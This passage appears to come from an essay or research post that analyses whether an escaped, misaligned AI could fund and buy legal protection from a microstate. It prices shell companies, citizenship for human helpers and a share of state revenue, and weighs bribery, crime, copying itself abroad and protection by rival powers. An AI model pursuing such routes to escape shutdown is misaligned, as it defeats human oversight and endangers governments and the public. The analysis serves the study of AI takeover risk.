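At July's success rate of 15.8%, it would have lost about $55 on each attempt. The $98 figure is rough, because the spending limit used for the November score may have been different and many attempts would cost less than the limit. The average price is reasonable to use because the Center for AI Safety found that the models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer.

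The table compares that profit with some prices for sovereign rights. Anguilla's 2026 budget projected revenue of about US$221 million, and Nauru's government takes in a similar amount, so a tenth of the revenue of a microstate like these is about $22 million a year.

| Purchase | Price | Projects the AI would have to attempt |
|---|---|---|
| A .ai domain name for two years, wholesale | $140 | 2 |
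| A shell company | about $2,000 | about 20 |
| Nauruan citizenship for a human helper | $105,000 | about 1,100 |
| Caribbean citizenship for a human helper | $200,000 | about 2,000 |
| A tenth of a microstate's revenue | $22 million a year | about 225,000 a year |

An AI could apparently afford the paperwork. The plan starts to fail when the AI tries to become important to the host's budget, which would take more than 600 freelance projects a day. Its work would fall short of a professional's standard on nearly three in five of them. Some clients might accept slightly worse work, but many would leave bad reviews and hire someone else. For work other than freelance projects, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

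Competition could also remove the profit. Siddiq and Zhang (2026) found that in freelance work more exposed to AI, clients care more about price and less about skill and experience, and they shift towards cheaper workers. Anyone can rent Fable 5.2 for $8 per million tokens (small pieces of text) that it reads and $40 per million that it writes, so a misaligned AI would have many rivals with the same abilities. On the assumptions above, it would break even at about $363 per project, and a 40% fall in prices would eliminate its profit.

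An AI that earned its money by renting someone else's model would also depend on that model's developer, which could close the account. One that ran its own copy would need chips. Even if it earned $221 million, as much as Anguilla's whole projected revenue, that would equal less than two hours of worldwide spending on data centres this year.

Bribing one minister would be cheaper than paying the state, but the next minister could reverse the decision. If the AI's company then took the state to arbitration, it could lose its claim because of the bribe.

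Crime could bring in much more than freelance work. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes that North Korea has stolen billions of dollars through hacking and cryptocurrency theft, and warns that an escaped AI could do the same. One billion dollars would be more than four years of a microstate's revenue. But if a host lived on stolen money, larger states would have good reason to cut off its banks, as they did to Nauru. Shulman's AI avoids the problem of money by giving its host technology instead.

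Delaware's proposed trial of AI-managed companies could provide direct evidence on whether an AI could earn enough to buy legal cover, because each company would have to log its activities. If several of them stayed profitable for a year after paying for their own computing power, with little help from their owners, lack of money would no longer be a strong objection. The objection would remain strong if AI agents got better at the work but the prices they could charge fell just as fast.

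### How much is a delay worth?

Delay is less attractive to an AI if everyone else's computing capacity is growing. The world's AI computing capacity has grown by about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If that continued, the share held by an AI with a fixed number of chips would fall to 30% of its original size after one year and 9% after two. Its opponents would also have better AI systems to use against it. To keep its share, it would have to more than triple its hardware every year, and large shipments would be hard to hide on a small island.

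The risk that the host will surrender the building matters less if the AI needs to do only a fixed amount of work to reach its goal. Copying itself to other countries might take days, and designing a weapon might take months. After that, it could do without the building.

The value of delay also depends on how quickly governments could otherwise act. The forum post *Who is responsible for shutting down rogue AI?* suggests that the responsible agency hold shutdown drills. If drills showed that officials could find and remove an escaped AI within days, a host that held them off for six months would make a great difference. The host would add much less if removal took a year even with every government cooperating, and almost nothing if copies usually spread abroad before anyone asked the host for help.

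### Would a rival power protect the host?

A microstate can't resist a major power for long on its own, but another power might help it. Russia has sent warships to escort tankers that other countries wanted to stop. Shulman thinks great powers that distrust each other might trade a lot for access to the most advanced AI. A rival of the United States might also block sanctions just to obstruct it, especially if the danger was unclear. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky expects that people could see an AI headquarters gathering resources and still be unsure how serious the threat was.

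However, a misaligned AI would also endanger the state protecting it. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that if one state loses control of its AI, every state is at risk, and that rivals may sabotage or physically disable threatening AI sites. Shulman uses a historical example to show that alliances with such an AI are plausible: most of the fighters who overthrew the Aztec empire were local people allied with the Spanish. But the example should also worry a potential ally, because the Spanish gradually subjugated those local people too.

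A weak country may even be a convenient place to attack. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo discusses his team's plan for an American-Chinese agreement on AI. The plan suggests that the United States could build new data centres in Mongolia and China could build them in Canada. If the agreement collapsed, each side could destroy the other's data centres without bloodshed or a world war. Mongolia and Canada would presumably have agreed to the risk in advance, unlike a government that had promised to protect an AI. But the plan assumes that bombing a data centre in a third country is much less dangerous than bombing one in America or China, and the same would apply to one in Nauru.

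An agreement between the United States and China to report escaped AI systems and help shut them down, wherever they were, would be good evidence that a country hosting one couldn't count on either of them for protection. Without such an agreement, the best evidence would come from the first serious incident in which a small country refused to switch off a data centre. If China or Russia then vetoed sanctions or sent ships to defend it, other governments with sovereign rights to sell would see that a host could get protection.
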